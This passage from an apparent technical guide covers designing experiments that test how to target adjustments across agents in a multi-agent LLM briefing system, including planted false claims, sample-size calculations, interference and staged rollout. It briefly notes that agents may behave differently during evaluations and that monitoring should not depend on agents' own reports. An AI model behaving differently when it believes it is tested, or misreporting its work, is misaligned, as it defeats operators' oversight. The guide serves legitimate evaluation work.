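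Hołowacz and Bródka (2026), in *Beyond Individual Influence*, show the danger of clustering initial supporters too much. They simulated 1,000 people with two sets of contacts, such as colleagues and friends. A person adopted an opinion only if four contacts sampled from each set all agreed on it. Packing the initial supporters into tight groups was the worst of the six strategies, often no better than random choice, even though the adoption rule would seem to favour it. The groups had only 16 to 25 members, so 50 supporters could fill two or three of them and have few links to anyone else. Without random changes of opinion, the best strategy was to choose well-connected people while avoiding the neighbours of those already chosen.

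Neither simulation used AI agents, and nobody seems to have measured a threshold for how carefully agents check their work. If probes show nearly proportional responses, the operator can rely on the column sums and use the cost rule to decide how far to spread the budget. If probes show thresholds, the operator should adjust the hub if possible. Otherwise, it should make enough adjustments in one team to pass the threshold, plus one extra if the threshold is uncertain, before starting on the next team.

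## Testing a targeting rule before relying on it

A ranking of agents is a prediction, and an error in the links, the signs or the cost rule can make it wrong. The operator can test the ranking by adjusting the highest-ranked agents and checking whether fewer false claims reach the staff than under a simpler plan with the same budget.

### Five versions of the deployment

The operator runs separate copies of the briefing system in five versions.

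| Version | Agents the operator adjusts |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted | None |
| Calculated centrality | Those with the highest column sums when every declared link has the same weight |
| Measured influence | Those with the highest column sums in the matrix built from probes |
| Random | Agents drawn by lot, with a new draw for each copy |
| Equal shares | All five, by the same amount |

The four adjusted versions must use the same amount of resources. The measured ranking also needs probes, which took 704 briefings in the earlier example. An operator who will use the ranking only once should let the other versions use as many resources on extra adjustment as the probes required.

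If both rankings lead to the same plan, one version can test both. The random version shows whether the ranking contains useful information. It also tests the linear model. In that model, when costs are linear, giving the whole budget to a random agent produces the same average gain as splitting it equally (2.31 in the solved star). A clear gap between these two versions would mean that effects are not additive.

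The operator must test the ranking on questions they did not use to build it, just as Li and colleagues tested their fitted weights on network shapes left out of the fitting. It is best to set aside whole topics before the first probe, because influence may vary by topic.

The operator can make failures easy to count by planting one false claim in the sources for each question and recording a failure if the finished briefing repeats it. The planted claims should look like ordinary errors, because agents may behave differently during an evaluation, as six national cyber security agencies warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Whoever grades the briefings shouldn't know which version produced each one.

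### Why the operator must compare whole copies

Adjusting two workers in one copy and comparing them with the other two gives the wrong estimate of the total effect, though it would take fewer resources. Suppose the operator raises two workers' baselines by ten claims each in the solved star. Those two then verify 12.8 more claims each, and the other two verify 2.8 more each because the orchestrator passes on part of the effect. The difference of ten claims per adjusted worker would put the total gain at 20, but total checking rises by 41.

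The difference would be ten claims for any value of β, because all four workers respond to the same orchestrator. The comparison therefore removes the spillovers that the ranking depends on.

Statisticians call this problem interference, meaning that the treatment of one unit affects the outcome of another. According to *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017), the usual average effect is not well defined under interference, because more than one treatment may affect a unit's outcome. For example, the effect of adjusting one worker could mean its effect when no other agent is adjusted or when all of them are.

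Vaccine researchers have the same difficulty, since vaccinating one person can also protect their neighbours. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes trials that assign whole communities at random, on the assumption that people affect others only within their own community. In the briefing system, the equivalent of a community is a complete copy of the system with all five agents.

Copies meet this assumption only if they share no folders, memory or stored search results. If they shared a folder, careful notes from the adjusted copies could improve the unadjusted copies' work and hide part of the adjustment's benefit. More runs wouldn't fix this. *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing* (2017) warns of the temptation to rely on large samples instead of making assumptions about interference when it is complicated.

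The operator also can't simply borrow the formulas for trials that treat only part of each group. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that researchers often assume only the fraction of members treated matters, not which ones. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) relies on this assumption. If it were true of the briefing system, there would be no reason to target particular agents. Comparing whole plans avoids the assumption.

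Some direct evidence comes from language models. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of one model private notes about a budget and had them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. The copies then answered a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Their answers had moved further from their earlier ones than the answers of copies that never talked had.

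Conversation may not be the main cause of the extra movement, because copies that wrote privately for the same number of steps showed about three quarters of it, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Still, Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each group as one observation. They calculate that treating the eight agents as independent would overstate the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, although in some conditions the agents' answers may not have been correlated at all.

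A briefing can count as one observation if the copy starts fresh each time. If the agents remember earlier briefings, all the briefings from one copy share a history, so the operator needs many copies as well as many briefings.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose a planted claim gets through in 10% of briefings with equal shares and in 7% with the targeted plan. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately:

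n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, so the test would wrongly find a difference in 5% of cases where the plans were equally good. The 0.84 sets 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The result is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0651) / 0.03², or about 1,350 runs per version.

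| Failure rate with equal shares | Failure rate with targeting | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| 10% | 7% | 1,350 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 2% | 135 |

Testing all five versions would take about 6,750 briefings. This is a lot for one company, though Li and colleagues' study used about 240,000 task executions. An operator who can't run all five should start with the most important comparison, between equal shares and the better-supported ranking. Testing equal shares against all three other plans increases the risk that at least one comparison gives a false result by chance. Dividing the 5% among the three comparisons corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 1,800 runs per version.

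Using the same questions in every version can reduce the number needed. Suppose 5% of questions fail only with equal shares, 2% fail only with targeting, and another 5% fail with both. The failure rates are still 10% and 7%, but about 610 questions are enough, because the questions that fail with both plans count equally against each. The questions should all be different, because running ten questions 135 times each would produce 1,350 runs but show little about any other question.

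Memory, by contrast, raises the number of briefings needed. If each copy writes 50 briefings and the correlation between failures in the same copy is 0.05, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, to about 4,670 briefings per version, from 94 copies.

### What smaller tests can establish

With 500 runs per version, the operator would detect the difference between 10% and 7% only about 40% of the time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst scores of the same unchanged agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. An operator who ran each plan once on 500 questions could easily see a three-point gap by chance.

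With only a few runs of each plan, a tester can pick the wrong one almost as often as the right one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared combinations of coding agents and models. The weaker combination came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible comparisons based on three runs each.

A short test with no failures doesn't rule out a high failure rate. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) points out that zero failures in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

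A small test can still find large effects, and it can measure checking more easily than failures. Suppose the total number of verified claims varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of ten. With linear costs, the linear model predicts that targeting the orchestrator will add 11 more claims than equal shares, which takes about 13 runs per version to detect. With quadratic costs, the predicted advantage is only 3%, and detecting it takes about 690 runs per version. The operator should make this calculation before testing. If the predicted difference is too small to matter, equal shares is the sensible choice and the ranking doesn't need a test.

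A rise in checking supports the influence matrix, but the operator still has to count the false claims that reach the staff.

### What to record

| Record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| System-level failures | Share of finished briefings that repeat the planted claim, with serious errors counted separately |
| Ordinary task success | Quality of the briefings apart from the planted claim, and how many the system completes |
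| Cost | Computation, delay, false alarms and staff time, including time spent on the ranking |
| Behaviour of unadjusted agents | Claims each one verifies, compared with the same agent in the unadjusted version |

Testers need to record failures separately from task success because an agent can do its job and still cause harm. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested agents on 12 realistic tasks, such as customer service. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*, agents sometimes completed a task but mishandled data.

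Comparing unadjusted agents in the adjusted network with agents in the unadjusted version measures spillover directly, which is the main reason to include an unadjusted version. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) describes the same method for human groups, in which researchers compare untreated members of treated groups with members of groups where nobody was treated.

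The operator should also log what each agent read and its provisional conclusions. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), many changes in agents' beliefs did not show in the text of their messages. That study used small networks and only two random seeds, so it doesn't establish how common such changes are, but these logs are easy to keep.

### Signs that the model is wrong

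**Effects stop adding up.** The operator can test for this by adjusting one worker, then a different worker, then both. In the solved star, the gains should be about 20, 20 and 41 claims. A much larger joint gain suggests a threshold, and a much smaller one suggests that some agents have reached a ceiling. With the same run-to-run variation as before, detecting a ten-claim difference from the expected joint gain takes about 32 runs in each of four versions (neither worker adjusted, each one alone, and both).

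**Agents with no declared link affect each other.** When the operator adjusts two workers by ten claims each, the other two should verify 2.8 more claims each. If the workers also read each other's notes through links of weight 0.5, that increase would be 22 once their checking settled. An unexplained rise is a reason to repeat the earlier probe for hidden channels and check that the copies share nothing.

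**The ranking changes between task sets.** The operator can divide the probe results by topic and calculate the column sums for each topic. If four workers had identical influence, their order would vary by chance, and the same worker would come first in two sets only a quarter of the time. A change in order matters if it is larger than the margin of error and alters the plan, for example if the orchestrator ranks first on one topic and last on another.

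**Unadjusted agents move in the wrong direction.** If the model predicts that workers will check more when the orchestrator does, but they check less, β has the wrong sign for those links. The operator should stop using the ranking and measure the links again.

### Releasing the change in stages

A plan that passes the test can still fail on real work. The operator can first run the adjusted copy on real questions while the staff still receive briefings from the old one. The adjusted copy can then handle 5% of low-risk questions, then 25%, then all of them. At every stage, one copy should process each briefing from start to finish, because mixing adjusted and unadjusted agents would bring back the interference problem.

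Before each stage, the operator should decide what result would stop the release, and keep the old prompts, models and memory so it can restore them. The system that detects problems should not depend on the agents' own reports. If copies share a resource, a gradual release may not reveal a problem until most of them use the new version.

Official guidance supports this approach in general terms. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends testing before deployment, gradual release and continuous monitoring. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* summarises the advice as testing both the individual agents and the multi-agent system in realistic environments. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies advises organisations to use agents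 only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and warns that one error can cause failures across a system of connected agents.

More detailed methods are still in development. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, IMDA is preparing guidelines for testing agentic applications. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund work on new ways to evaluate multi-agent deployments. An operator therefore can't expect existing guidance to settle how to compare targeting plans.

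### When to test again

IMDA recommends managing changes carefully because a small change can have a large effect, especially in a complex system. Which tests the operator should repeat depends on the change.

- After a model update, it should probe the adjusted agent again, along with any other agents that run on the updated model.
- After adding a tool, it should look for new undeclared channels.
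- After adding an agent, it should recalculate the ranking and measure the new links. A fifth worker in the solved star would raise the gain from adjusting the orchestrator from 34 to 45 claims. It would also lower the highest stable β from 0.5 to about 0.45.

Repeating the full comparison after every change would be too expensive for most operators. A shorter test with about 200 runs each of the old and new versions would detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20%. It would miss most smaller rises, so the operator should combine results over several months and repeat the full comparison if the failure rate drifts upward or any of the warning signs appears.

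### When to treat all agents equally

Adjusting all agents equally should be the default, because it doesn't depend on a ranking that can be wrong or go out of date. With 1,350 runs of each plan and failure rates near 10% and 7%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.1 percentage points. The operator should use the targeted plan only if its failure rate is at least 2.1 points lower than that of the equal plan.

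This rule will sometimes reject a useful ranking. If the true advantage is three points, the test will miss it about one time in five. An operator who wants to miss it less often can plan a larger test, but shouldn't keep adding runs until the result looks favourable, because that makes a false positive more likely.

The operator should also return to equal shares if targeting lowers the average failure rate but causes more serious errors, or if its advantage disappears on topics left out of the ranking. If the targeted and random plans do equally well and both beat equal shares, concentrating the budget helps but the ranking does not, so the operator can choose whichever agent is easiest to adjust and monitor.
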